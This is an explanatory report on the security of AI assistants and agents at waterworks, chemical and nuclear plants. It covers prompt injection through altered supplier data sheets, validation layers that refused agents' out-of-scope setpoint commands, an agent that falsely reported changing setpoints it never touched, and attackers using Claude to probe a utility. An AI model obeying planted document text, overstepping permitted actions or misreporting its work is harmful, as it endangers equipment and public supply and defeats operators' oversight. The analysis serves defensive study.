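A work order stays on the business network until a technician takes it to the pump, but the other two tools need no technician. If the agent can use the engineering software, a sentence in a supplier's PDF at Purdue level 4 can lead to a new stopping level in the PLC at level 1, which applies every time the tank fills after that. The SCADA tool can change the pump's speed immediately.

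The firewalls between the levels may not stop either change, because the engineers had to open a connection for the agent. The command comes from an approved account, is in the right format, and is for an action the account is allowed to take. CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access to that network. This suits an assistant that only analyses data, but an agent that changes setpoints has to send commands into the network.

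Most tests of such agents have taken place in simulation. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that guarantees are weakest where a model's output goes straight to the equipment. According to the survey, direct control by an LLM is rarely suitable, and then mainly for slow processes that tolerate delay.

One recent exception, *Narrow and Deep* (2026), used a working plant with setpoints for chilled water, supply air, a fan and a moisture-absorbing rotor. Over 14 runs, LLM agents sent 61 commands to a software layer that checked each one before it could change a setpoint. The layer refused 25. Fifteen were for setpoints the agent was not allowed to change in that run, nine would have exceeded a limit on the total change, and one would have changed a setpoint too much in a single step. The agents still brought the temperature or other controlled variable into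 its target range in 12 of the 14 runs.

Eleven of the refused commands would have changed the chilled-water setpoint. The agents' reference material advised adjusting it together with the supply-air setpoint, so this advice probably led them to attempt changes they weren't permitted to make, with no attacker involved. The layer worked because it did not depend on the agents' understanding of the rules.

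A simulated chemical plant gives a clearer comparison between kinds of check. *OperAItor* (2026) tested agents that respond to faults in a plant that makes acetone. With no agent, 18 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop, at an estimated total cost of $399,000. With a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the number of stops depended on who or what checked its actions:

| Check on the agent's actions | Plant stops |
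|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| A second LLM as judge | 15 |
| Fixed rules about which actions are allowed | 7 |

The LLM judge did slightly worse than no check, while fixed rules nearly halved the number of stops. A larger model might have judged better, but any LLM judge can misread the situation the same way the agent does.

Other researchers check plans in a simulation before carrying them out. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, have the model propose a recovery plan, which an external validator must approve. *From Detection to Action* (2026) runs each plan through a simulated plant and checks the interlocks, the recovery time and how far and fast each actuator would move. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) also rejects changes that stay within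 the limits but make control worse. These checks depend on correct limits. If the simulation's bearing limit comes from the altered data sheet, 110 °C will pass.

Those experiments mostly concerned faults and ordinary operation. *NRT-Bench* (2026) adds an attacker, who sends messages to a team of five LLM agents that jointly run a simulated plant. Software assigns each action an authority level, so an agent cannot label its own request routine. Low-impact actions take effect directly, attempts to disable safety systems are forbidden, and high-impact actions need approval from a fixed program that stands in for a person. The benchmark can therefore test whether agents try to get around the rules, but not whether a tired supervisor would approve a bad request.

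### Too slow for the machine, too fast for its supervisor

An LLM may take seconds or longer to answer, far longer than a PLC. This delay is one reason researchers usually place LLMs above the fast controllers rather than in place of them. *From Detection to Action* gives its agents a time budget, and the plant's safety system takes over if they find no safe plan within it. An attack that only slows the agents should then end in a safe shutdown, which stops production but protects the equipment.

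CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. This can happen even if the agent is slow by machine standards. Suppose a misled agent raises the pump's speed by 1% every ten seconds. Each step is too small to look alarming, but after ten minutes the speed has risen by a factor of 1.01<sup>60</sup>, or about 82%, which takes a pump from half speed to 91% of full speed. An operator who checks the screen every fifteen minutes may see the change only after it has happened.

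A limit on the total change would catch this, but a limit on each step would not. In the runs on the working plant, the total limit stopped nine commands, while the step limit stopped only one.

Requiring approval for every step removes the agent's speed advantage and gives the operator a new stream of requests. If nearly all of them are harmless, the operator can start approving them as automatically as the students checked the life-support readings.

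### One chain in numbers

A false output becomes a wrong action only if every step in the chain succeeds. If *M* means that the altered document misleads the model, *A* that the operator accepts the result, and *F* that a later check fails, then

P(wrong action) = P(*M*) × P(*A* given *M*) × P(*F* given *M* and *A*).

Multiplying illustrative values of 0.57, 0.3 and 0.05 gives 0.00855, or about 0.9% for each time the model reads the poisoned document. The 0.57 is the success rate that Watson and colleagues measured for attacks placed inside a source document. The 0.3 lies between the error rates of about 20% and 43% among the life-support students who had never seen the aid fail. The 0.05 is an assumption about a careful second person.

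The word "given" matters most in the last term because the chance of catching the error depends on which source the checker uses. A checker who reads the manufacturer's original manual has a good chance of finding the error, but one who opens the same altered data sheet may see the same false number. If the second checker fails half the time, the result rises to about 9%. The table changes one assumption at a time, and all of its results are illustrative.

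| Assumption | Model misled | Operator accepts | Check fails | Wrong actions per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.57 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.9% |
| Checker relies on the same document | 0.57 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.6% |
| Checker does so one time in five | 0.57 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 2.4% |
| Operator accepts more often | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Strong model facing known attacks | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0015% |

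Using a better model reduces the risk most, at least against attacks its developer has already seen. Among the human steps, whether the check is independent matters more than how cautious the operator is. A checker who uses the wrong document just one time in five nearly triples the risk.

Independence is also hard to keep. Some nuclear crews include a shift technical advisor to give an outside view. In one study that Bye describes, the advisor became another member of the team because the shift supervisor gave him tasks. The advisor seemed to have a better overview when he watched the crew by video from another room. Bye says the dependence of one human error on another is still a difficult question for reliability analysts.

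The percentages apply to a single reading. If the assistant retrieves the sheet 100 times and nobody removes it, the starting values give an average of 0.9 wrong actions, and the shared-document case gives 8.6. These averages hold even if the readings are not independent, but they assume that nobody learns from a caught error. That is pessimistic, because a planner who notices the false limit will probably report it.

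### What stops most chains

A wrong action does not necessarily cause an accident. Suppose a separate switch cuts the motor's power when the bearing reaches 90 °C, and fails one time in a hundred. The 0.9% chance of a wrong action then means about a 0.009% chance of an accident.

Physics also limits the damage. A pump has a maximum flow, and a large tank may take hours to fill, which gives people time to notice. A second reading also helps if it comes from a different source. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, and against their own senses. A technician at the pump may hear a worn bearing or smell hot grease even if the AI's output is wrong.

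These protections have two weaknesses. An interlock prevents damage by stopping the equipment, so an attacker who only wants to cut off the water can succeed by triggering it. People can also change a protective device's settings. If the false work order tells the technician to raise the switch's trip point from 90 °C to 120 °C "to match the new limit", the switch fails for the same reason as the checker who trusted the data sheet.

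### Harm within the permitted limits

Interlocks trip only when conditions are dangerous, so they don't prevent the slower damage that less severe conditions cause. A bearing that runs at 88 °C is above the supplier's limit of 80 °C but doesn't trip the switch, which is set to 90 °C. It wears faster and may fail months later, when few people will connect the failure to an old work order.

A false maintenance interval is even harder to notice. If the assistant gives planners a greasing interval of 12 months for the bearing instead of three, no sensor records the missing grease. The standby pump may have the same data sheet and get the same interval. Both pumps could then wear out at about the same time, leaving no working spare.

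Changing setpoints can do harm even when every value stays within its allowed range. Suppose an agent lowers the level at which the PLC stops the pump from 4 metres to 3.2 and leaves the starting level at 3. The tank cannot overflow and no alarm sounds, but the pump adds a fifth as much water in each cycle. At the same demand and pumping rate, it starts five times as often, which wears out the motor faster. The average level drops from 3.5 to 3.1 metres, so the town has less water in reserve for a fire or a power cut.

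The historian's records could reveal all three problems if someone checks the trend in motor current, bearing temperature or the number of starts. This check is less reliable if the person asks the same misled assistant to summarise the trend.

### When the model invents the fact

An assistant can produce the wrong limit without any attack, because LLMs sometimes invent plausible facts, or "hallucinate". CISA warns that such false information can lead to unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment or halted production. Yamani and colleagues raise the same concern about a proposed chat tool that would tell nuclear staff the current state of their plant.

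*Narrow and Deep* describes a case in which an agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported during that time that it had changed a setpoint five times. It gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of the changes. Twice it found that the real setpoint had not moved, and it attributed the difference to the plant. If the plant had needed those changes, an operator who read only the reports would have believed that the agent was dealing with the problem.

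Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the evidence it had collected for that response, compared with 4% to 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took readings from the plant every time. These are not error rates, because an unsupported claim can still be true.

Users usually cannot tell whether a model's false statement is a hallucination or the result of an attack. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted misinformation in a model's answers to represent hallucinations, outdated knowledge or prompt injection. The same method could represent all three because each reaches the user as a confident false statement.

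If the assistant invented 110 °C, a planner who opens the data sheet will still find 80 °C and can catch the error. If an attacker changed the visible number, the sheet matches the false answer. If the attacker used hidden white text instead, the visible page contradicts the answer, so the planner may blame the model and never suspect the document.

Attackers can also choose the most damaging value, support it with a false reason and place it where several people will rely on it. A model's own inventions are less targeted, but they can occur on any day without an attacker. Suppose staff receive 100 answers a day and one in a thousand contains a dangerous invention. If the chance that staff accept it is again 0.3 and the chance that the check fails is again 0.05, the plant would take a wrong action about once every two years.

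If the model invented the limit, the plant needs to correct the work order and look for similar mistakes by the model. If an attacker altered a document, the plant also has to find that document, any others from the same source and every order that drew on them. Staff who are used to hallucinations may correct the limit, assume the model made it up and leave the poisoned data sheet in the store, where it could affect the answer to the next planner's question.

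## Which of these risks are new and which are inherited

Many of the risks of generative models have precedents that involve no AI. For example, a dishonest supplier could always print a wrong bearing limit in a manual, and a planner could copy it into a work order. Engineers who build a threat model for a control system usually make six assumptions about how attacks and failures work. Generative models strain all six, but so did earlier attacks and accidents.

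### Getting in, and telling data from commands

The first assumption is that an attacker needs either access to a system, such as a password, or a flaw in its software. Whoever alters the data sheet needs neither, because the assistant at the waterworks reads the sheet as part of its normal operation. Employees have always had the same weakness, since a forged invoice can trick a clerk into paying without any software flaw. The main difference is scale, because one data sheet can mislead assistants at many companies. Unlike with a clerk, an attacker can also practise on a copy of the model first.

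Some control equipment doesn't fit the assumption either. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) describes two waves of attacks in July 2026 on industrial devices that their owners had left exposed to the internet. In the second wave, the attackers' malware sent commands directly to the devices, without a break-in or a stolen password.

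The second assumption is that software can keep data apart from commands, which an LLM can't do reliably. In 2024 Fritz and his co-workers introduced SEP, a benchmark that measures how well models keep the two apart, and he reports that current models have difficulty doing so.

Database injection exploited the same confusion between data and instructions decades ago, and the confusion also occurs inside controllers. Forescout, a security company, studied a PLC whose login service did not check the length of a username. An overlong username could spill into neighbouring memory, and the device could then run part of the username as program code. Parameterised queries fix the database flaw, and a length check fixes the controller flaw. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for an LLM, because the data sheet is supposed to influence the answer, so this risk is the clearest break with the past among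 the six.

### Repeatable behaviour and patches

Engineers also expect a component to respond the same way whenever it gets the same input. An LLM may not, which makes testing slower. If it answers a particular question wrongly 1% of the time, a tester has to ask that question about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. An operator can turn off most of the randomness, but a small change in the question's wording can still change the answer.

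Conventional software can be erratic too. In August 2003, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stalled because two processes tried to change the same data at the same moment. The fault depended on such exact timing that engineers took weeks to find it. FirstEnergy's operators didn't know that their alarms had stopped, and they missed the early stages of a blackout that eventually affected about 50 million people. Engineers could remove the bug once they had found it, whereas variation in an LLM's answers comes from the way the model works.

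The fourth assumption is that a vendor can patch a flaw once someone finds it. No patch is known to eliminate prompt injection, and a backdoor can survive further training. However, industrial operators already run equipment with flaws that have no patch. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* describes one in Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers that lets an attacker bypass the login. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in March 2026, after attackers linked to Iran used it. Even when a patch exists, a plant may have to stop a process to install it.

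Operators usually isolate an unpatched controller behind a firewall that lets only one or two engineering computers through. An LLM is harder to isolate because its usefulness depends on reading manuals, emails and reports from outside. Flaws without patches are therefore an inherited problem, but isolation limits an LLM's usefulness more than a controller's.

### Traces, and failures that stay separate

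Investigators expect an intrusion to leave traces, such as an unfamiliar login or an unexpected connection. An altered data sheet may leave none, because everyone who handles it is doing ordinary work through a valid account.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, hid its effects differently. It changed the speed of Iranian uranium centrifuges while replaying recordings of normal readings on the operators' screens. Operators at many plants would miss even obvious traces of an attack. According to daily.dev's summary of an annual report by the industrial security company Dragos, fewer than 10% of OT networks have any security monitoring, and 82% of their owners have no criteria for when to investigate an anomaly.

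An LLM can make an investigation easier. If the operator stores every question, retrieved passage and answer, investigators can find the false sentence and everyone who received it. A phone call that deceives an employee usually leaves a much poorer record. But somebody has to suspect the document before they will look for it.

The last assumption is that separate systems fail separately. Two assistants that share a base model may fail together, but this risk is inherited, because refrigeration systems in different shops may also fail together. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) reports that one attack disrupted refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets, which suggests that the shops shared some equipment or software.

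Reliability engineers have a standard way to allow for shared faults. If each of two systems fails with probability *p*, and a fraction *β* of those failures has a cause that affects both, then

P(both fail) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)<sup>2</sup>.

If each system fails 1% of the time (*p* = 1%) and the failures have no shared causes, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause (*β* = 0.1), both fail together about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often. Engineers can estimate *β* for pumps and valves from decades of failure records, but they have no comparable records for LLMs.

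### The CSIRO framework

In August 2026, Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposed a broader way to sort these risks. They group them into five dimensions, based on how risk arises and spreads. Within each dimension, they separate the risks that infrastructure operators inherit from those that newer AI intensifies or adds. The last column of the table gives the number of sources they found for each dimension.

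| Dimension | Inherited | Intensified | New | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence: what attackers and defenders can do | Automated attack tools | Speed and scale | AI agents that use tools and coordinate stages of an attack | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways: how a compromise gets in through data, models or suppliers | Poisoning, backdoors, copying of models | Reliance on a few suppliers; leaks of private data | Document retrieval, connected tools, shadow AI | 65 |
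| Cross-system propagation: how a failure spreads | Cascades between services that depend on each other | Many operators relying on one model | Software links that carry failures at machine speed | 23 |
| Control authority: who really decides the outcome | Automation bias, badly specified goals | Persuasive or opaque advice | Agents that act before people can intervene | 40 |
| Response capacity: how well an organisation detects, contains and recovers | Staff shortages, fragmented rules | Dependence on secretive vendors | Incidents that involve prompts, models and tool permissions | 35 |

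Thapa and colleagues screened 250 records, most published between January 2015 and January 2026, and kept 226. A source can count under several dimensions, so the column totals 320. About 69% of the sources deal with capabilities and only about 10% with spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues caution that these counts measure how much researchers have published, not how often incidents happen. They also acknowledge that sorting the sources took judgement, and that categories chosen in advance may have hidden risks that don't fit them. The labels "inherited" and "new" depend on the same judgement.

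Their main illustration is the electricity grid operator whose assistant recommends an unsafe switching action because an attacker has altered one of its sources. A list of attacks would put this under prompt injection, data poisoning or supply-chain compromise, depending on how the false text got in. The five dimensions cover the whole event:

- **Capability:** the attacker uses AI to prepare a convincing manipulation.
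- **Infiltration:** the false information arrives through a document, a model update or a tool that staff use without approval.
- **Propagation:** the switching changes protection settings or the plan for which power stations will run, so the trouble spreads to neighbouring systems and tools.
- **Control:** the human operator has the authority to refuse, but can't easily check the reasoning.
- **Response:** the grid company and the vendor are unsure which of them should find and fix the fault, so the diagnosis takes longer.

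The framework's most useful additions are control and response, which a list of attacks would leave out. The same altered manual does much less damage at a company that can trace it in an hour than at one that needs a week.

The framework is less useful for deciding what to fix first, because a serious event can involve all five dimensions, as the grid scenario does, and the framework gives no probabilities or costs. Good conventional threat modeling requires engineers to follow an attack path to its physical consequences, and doing so would raise many of the same questions.

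Thapa and colleagues conclude that frontier AI changes the structure of risk as well as its size, but in their detailed analysis they describe only about five of 21 risk categories as different in kind from older risks. One of those five is shadow AI, and two others are mostly about speed. None of the 21 is devoted to prompt injection, which the paper mentions mainly as a label for part of the grid scenario and as something to test for. This gap is surprising because the missing boundary between data and commands has the strongest claim to be new.

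### Cascades between infrastructures

A failure in one service can bring down another that depends on it. Thapa and colleagues start from an older scheme with four kinds of dependence. A physical link exists when a waterworks needs electricity for its pumps. The 2003 blackout spread through such a link to Cleveland, where pumps lost power and many homes lost water. A cyber link exists when a waterworks' control room needs a data network, and a geographic link exists when a power cable and a water main cross the same bridge. Logical links cover the rest, such as the effect of electricity prices on a factory's output.

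AI could add undocumented links between infrastructure systems. One of the paper's examples begins with a poisoned forecast of electricity demand. The grid operator schedules the wrong amount of generation, some lines carry too much current, and protective relays disconnect them. The current moves to other lines, more relays trip, and the outage spreads to services that need the power. This chain of failures doesn't require a generative model, because most models that forecast demand are predictive.

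Automated protection can also make a disturbance worse, even when each agent follows its own rule correctly. For example, one agent might disconnect customers to relieve an overloaded line, and another might respond to the drop in demand by shutting down a generator. The first agent would then detect a shortage and disconnect more customers, enlarging the outage.

Electrical failures can already spread quickly without AI. In the 2003 blackout, trouble built up for hours, but the final collapse took less than ten minutes, and automatic relays drove much of it. For electricity, Thapa and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they argue that physical failures spread over hours, which gives operators time to respond, whereas AI could spread them at the speed of automation. A generative model may matter more during the slow build-up, when operators in several control rooms are still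 deciding what to do and could all receive the same bad advice.

The group itself says only that AI "plausibly" introduces new links, and that cascades of this kind are hard to observe or confirm.

### Exposed controllers and old software

Many industrial security specialists consider these concerns less urgent than much simpler weaknesses. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* describes the usual pattern, in which a utility connects a PLC to a cellular modem, leaves it reachable from the public internet and often keeps a default or weak password. In late July 2026, attackers hit 30 community water systems in Minnesota. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some US utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation.

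Other attackers have done more than lock operators out. In July, CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) added advice on detecting malicious changes to reusable blocks of PLC code. According to the security consultancy 1898 & Co. (2026), investigators had found such code at a victim's site, where it had disabled the alarm and shutdown logic. A similar change at the waterworks could let the tank overflow without warning, and the attacker would not need to deceive an assistant or a planner.

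Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR that disrupting industrial equipment at scale "now depends on exposure, not skill". The July attacks support his claim, since they reached thousands of devices in more than two dozen countries with malware that Dragos calls unsophisticated. An operator with a PLC on the open internet should disconnect it before worrying about hidden text in data sheets, because an attacker who can change a pump's settings directly has no reason to plant a false limit and wait months for a planner to read it.

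This argument is weaker for nuclear plants. Their operators have usually isolated the control equipment already, but they still have to accept manuals, inspection reports and suppliers' notices from outside, so a document may be one of the few ways for an attacker to reach the plant. Past attacks are also a poor guide to the risks of tools that most plants have only just started using, mainly to search records.

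### How attackers use AI

Attackers also use AI themselves, which speeds up their search for all of these weaknesses, old and new. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion in January 2026 at a water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker, who showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, had Anthropic's Claude explore the utility's office network. Claude identified one server as a gateway to control equipment, flagged it as a valuable target and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the OT network.

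Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to build attack tools from days or weeks to hours. The attacker could therefore use familiar techniques against control systems sooner, but Dragos found no new ones.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, August 2026), a joint warning from the US National Security Agency and four other agencies, reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers. The scripts pose as monitoring tools and exploit known flaws and weak or default passwords. The agencies think the attackers are mostly scouting and testing for now, to prepare for later disruption. They say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed. Specialists made a similar point in Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026). This is compatible with Dragos's finding, since AI can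 make an attack much easier without making it new.

Attacks on a controller's own software are still difficult. Forescout used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to adapt an existing attack from one programmable logic controller (PLC) model to a similar one. The final stage took more than eight hours and $535.74 in usage fees, and a researcher had to steer Claude away from repeated dead ends. Forescout acknowledges that the researcher could have done the job faster and more cheaply alone. But Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the experiment probably understates what attackers can do now.

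Faster attacks make slow repairs riskier. A plant that installs patches once a year could previously count on few people being able to write an attack for its particular controller. Attackers can also use AI to produce hundreds of versions of a false data sheet and test them on a copy of the target's model.

### Whether a manipulated model has caused physical harm

An incident would settle this question if an attacker manipulated a generative model, a person or system acted on its output, and physical harm followed. None of the well-known cases in the table meets all three conditions.

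| Case | Physical effect | Role of the generative model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 attacks on US water systems | Outages, manual operation | None reported |
| Monterrey intrusion | None found | The attacker used it as a tool |
| Forescout's laboratory test | One controller permanently disabled | Researchers used it as a tool, and it made a mistake |
| EchoLeak, the Microsoft Copilot flaw | None | Researchers showed that an email could manipulate it |

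Forescout's test comes closest to physical harm. After the first attack worked, the researchers asked Claude to extend it. One of Claude's attempts wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and ruined the device. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers this case, so a simple count of AI incidents with damaged equipment could include it. But nobody had manipulated the model. Forescout concludes that the more immediate danger is an agent that has permission to act on physical equipment and takes the wrong action. That danger applies equally to an operator's own agent.

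These cases don't rule out the possibility that a manipulated model has caused physical harm. Few OT networks have monitoring, and staff could easily attribute a planted falsehood to hallucination or a slow failure to ordinary wear.

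## Nuclear cybersecurity assessment and what it leaves out

A 2009 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires US nuclear plants to show the agency how they protect their digital equipment from attack. Plants must provide "high assurance" that they adequately protect the computers and networks associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness. The protection must hold against attacks up to the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the adversaries a plant must be able to resist.

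The rule sets this goal, and each plant's cybersecurity plan describes how the plant will meet it. Plants can base the plan on the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 or on the Nuclear Energy Institute's template, NEI 08-09. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) reports that 54 of the 55 operating plants used NEI 08-09 and one used Guide 5.71. Both documents list 147 security controls. The current revision of NEI 08-09 dates from April 2010, well before today's LLMs, although the industry has since issued addendums.

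### Assessing a cooling pump

Staff at a nuclear plant begin by identifying critical systems, which are those that perform a safety, security or emergency function or are associated with one. A pump that supplies cooling water to the reactor after an accident belongs to such a system. Staff then look for critical digital assets, which are digital devices in the system whose compromise could affect the system's function. The controller that starts the pump is one, and a digital switch that cuts the motor's power when the bearing overheats is probably another. The bearing itself isn't digital, so the plant protects it under other rules.

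Next, staff assign each asset to a level in a layered network. Guide 5.71 numbers the levels in the opposite order from the Purdue Model, with the public internet at level 0 and the most heavily protected equipment at level 4. Data can flow outward from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back. A plant can enforce this with a one-way device that has a transmitter on the protected side, a receiver on the other, and no path for a return signal. Staff on the business network can then read the pump's temperature but can't send its controller a command.

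Staff then apply the controls, which cover matters such as who may log in, how technicians may use USB sticks and laptops, and how the plant responds to newly published software flaws. The industry has a simpler process for less important assets. Before staff modify a critical digital asset, they must evaluate how the change would affect its security.

Finally, the NRC inspects each plant for a week every three years, with a team of two inspectors and an outside specialist. Under its *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026), the team examines three critical systems and concentrates on what has changed since the last visit. The work takes about 70 hours, or about 45 if the plant demonstrates its defences in a realistic test. Until this year, inspections took place every two years with two outside specialists. The new schedule cuts inspections from 27 a year to 19. The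 NRC has 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, eight of whom had less than a year's experience when the inspector general's office counted them.

### Attacks that this stops well

The framework protects well against outsiders who try to reach plant equipment over a network. The attackers who hit US water systems in July 2026 looked for controllers on the open internet, and a nuclear plant that follows its plan has no critical digital assets there. A stolen office password is also of little use to an attacker, because the one-way device carries no commands inward.

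The same separation blocks the worst case for an AI agent. An agent on a nuclear plant's business network, unlike the one at the waterworks, has no connection through which it could change the cooling pump's speed, and the plant couldn't add such a connection without changing a protected boundary. The controls on portable media cover the other obvious way in, carrying malicious software past the boundary on a laptop or memory stick.

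Practice falls short of this design in places. NRC inspectors have recorded hundreds of deficiencies since 2022, though the total gives little indication of how serious they were.

### An assistant that controls nothing

Suppose the plant installs a document assistant on its business network, similar to the tools at Diablo Canyon or in NIVA. It reads manuals and helps planners write work packages for the cooling pump but has no connection to the pump. As at the waterworks, an attacker has altered a supplier's manual, and the false bearing limit of 110 °C ends up in a work package.

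The plant asks for the manual and receives it as an ordinary attachment. A technician then carries the false number to the pump on paper. The one-way device makes no difference because the number never passes through it.

If the technician has to enter 110 °C in the digital trip switch, the plant must evaluate the change first, which gives an engineer a chance to check the number against another source. But if the false figure is a greasing interval of 12 months rather than three, the cyber rule doesn't require an evaluation, because nobody modifies a digital asset.

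Under 10 CFR 73.54(a)(1), the plant must protect the assistant itself if it is "associated with" safety, security or emergency functions, or if it is a support system whose compromise "would adversely impact" those functions.

"Associated with" is broad enough to include software that helps write maintenance instructions for a safety pump. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2014), an industry group, complained to the NRC that paragraph (a)(1) had forced plants to apply controls to "hundreds to thousands of digital assets". It petitioned to limit the rule to preventing radiological sabotage, meaning deliberate damage that could release radiation. The NRC (2021) refused, so the broad wording remains.

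The case against including the assistant depends on the meaning of "adverse impact". According to the NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), Guide 5.71 defines it as a "direct deleterious effect" on a protected function, on the operation of systems, or on the integrity and confidentiality of data and software. A false answer affects the pump only if a planner and a technician act on it, so the effect looks indirect. The word "would" also requires a greater likelihood than "could", and with the illustrative starting values used earlier for the waterworks, fewer than one in a hundred readings of a poisoned document led to a wrong action.

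But the definition's examples of adverse impact include "reduction in reliability", which a missed greasing causes. The NRC's inspectors also ask whether an asset could impair a safety function "through direct interaction or through other means". That wording would fit the assistant well, but inspectors use the question to choose among assets the plant has already identified as critical.

Altering a manual in the document store would clearly damage the integrity of data, which is one of the harms that paragraph (a)(2) requires a plant to prevent. However, (a)(2) protects only the systems that (a)(1) includes. There is a strong case that (a)(1) includes a store that serves as the plant's official record of safety procedures, but the case is weaker for a copy made for an AI search tool, even if planners consult the copy far more often than the original.

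The assistant's outputs are almost certainly outside the cybersecurity rule, because a work order is a document, not a computer system or network. The NRC's quality assurance rule, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, applies instead, and requires authorised staff to review instructions for safety-related work before the plant issues them. This review is a safeguard, but the rule is decades older than LLMs and doesn't address whether a reviewer may check a draft with the same assistant that wrote it.

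Guide 5.71 also does not count an attack on a support system as having an adverse impact if the attack only makes a safety system operate as designed, without radiological sabotage. An attacker who used a false instruction to cause a safe but unnecessary shutdown might therefore stop a plant from supplying electricity without causing the kind of harm the guide is meant to prevent.

The more natural reading excludes a stand-alone document assistant, though a cautious operator could defend including it. The plant's staff decide first. If they leave the assistant off the list, inspectors, who choose three critical systems every three years, are unlikely to examine it.

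### The 2024 review of regulatory gaps

In June 2023 the NRC began a review of whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a research contractor, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found potential gaps in 71 of the guides. The NRC published SwRI's report in October 2024.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the reviewers asked whether AI could be used within a guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave adequate help in evaluating AI. They sorted the potential gaps into eight categories.

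| Category | The potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person performs a task that AI could perform |
| Special computations | Guides don't explain how to evaluate calculations made with AI |
| Testing before operation | AI may need extra tests, including tests of malfunction and fail-safe design |
| Habitable control rooms | Guides protect people in the room, but an autonomous plant might need to protect only equipment |
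| Periodic testing and monitoring | Guides assume that people carry out routine checks; this category has the most guides |
| Software for safety uses | Existing guides are adequate but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety support | LLMs could advise staff or write reports, but guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | Operators' roles may change, and guides don't settle how training should follow |

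No category deals with attacks on AI. Under testing before operation, however, SwRI advises plants to test AI systems thoroughly "from a cybersecurity standpoint", whether or not they perform a safety function. This advice would cover a document assistant, but it doesn't specify which attacks to try, how often to try them or what success rate to accept.

SwRI also recommends designs that detect abnormal inputs and outputs and stop errors from spreading. These measures work better against accidental errors than deliberate ones. A detector could flag a bearing limit of 1,100 °C, but it might miss a false limit of 110 °C planted in an ordinary-looking manual, because that number is believable.

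The omission is largely explained by the review's three questions. Two are about whether the guides hinder the use of AI, and the third is about whether a reviewer could evaluate it. A guide could pass on all three and still offer no protection against an attacker who alters the AI's inputs.

### Nine options and a small contract

SwRI made six recommendations. Four were for new guidance, on data quality, on testing for rare events, on fail-safe design and on checking AI calculations. The other two were to study what other federal agencies had done and to run a pilot with AI that the industry was likely to use. An NRC working group then considered how to respond. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, presented its nine options that September:

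- **Preferred:** a formal technical report, a research letter, interim guidance for NRC staff, a desk guide for staff, or one regulatory guide covering all uses of AI.
- **Less desirable:** revising existing guides one by one, relying on industry-wide AI standards, leaving everything as it is, or writing a new regulation.

None of the preferred options would impose a new legal duty on plants. Even a regulatory guide only describes one acceptable way to comply, and a plant can propose another. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to change than a regulation, which is a sensible reason to prefer it while the technology is changing fast. But guidance can't extend 10 CFR 73.54 to a document assistant if the rule's text doesn't cover it.

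The group suggested starting with topics where AI will soon affect regulated work, such as online monitoring and "AI for cybersecurity." "AI for cybersecurity" normally means using AI to defend a network, which is a different problem from defending the AI. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and NRC reviewers struggle to tell whether an assessment is complete.

The NRC addressed security more directly in May 2026, when it sought a contractor to study the cyber risks of AI at current and future reactors. According to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants*, the contractor would first list how plants use AI or plan to use it, then analyse the security risks and compare them with Guide 5.71 to find gaps. The NRC also wants a draft framework for assessing AI and a report to support future rules and guidance.

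This is close to what a plant with a document assistant needs, but the NRC capped the contract at $250,000. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, that buys about 1,670 hours, or just under a year of one person's time. It's unclear whether the NRC has awarded the contract. Guide 5.71 is also an awkward benchmark, because nearly every operating plant based its plan on NEI 08-09 and the NRC is now revising the guide.

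### What the 2026 reforms would change

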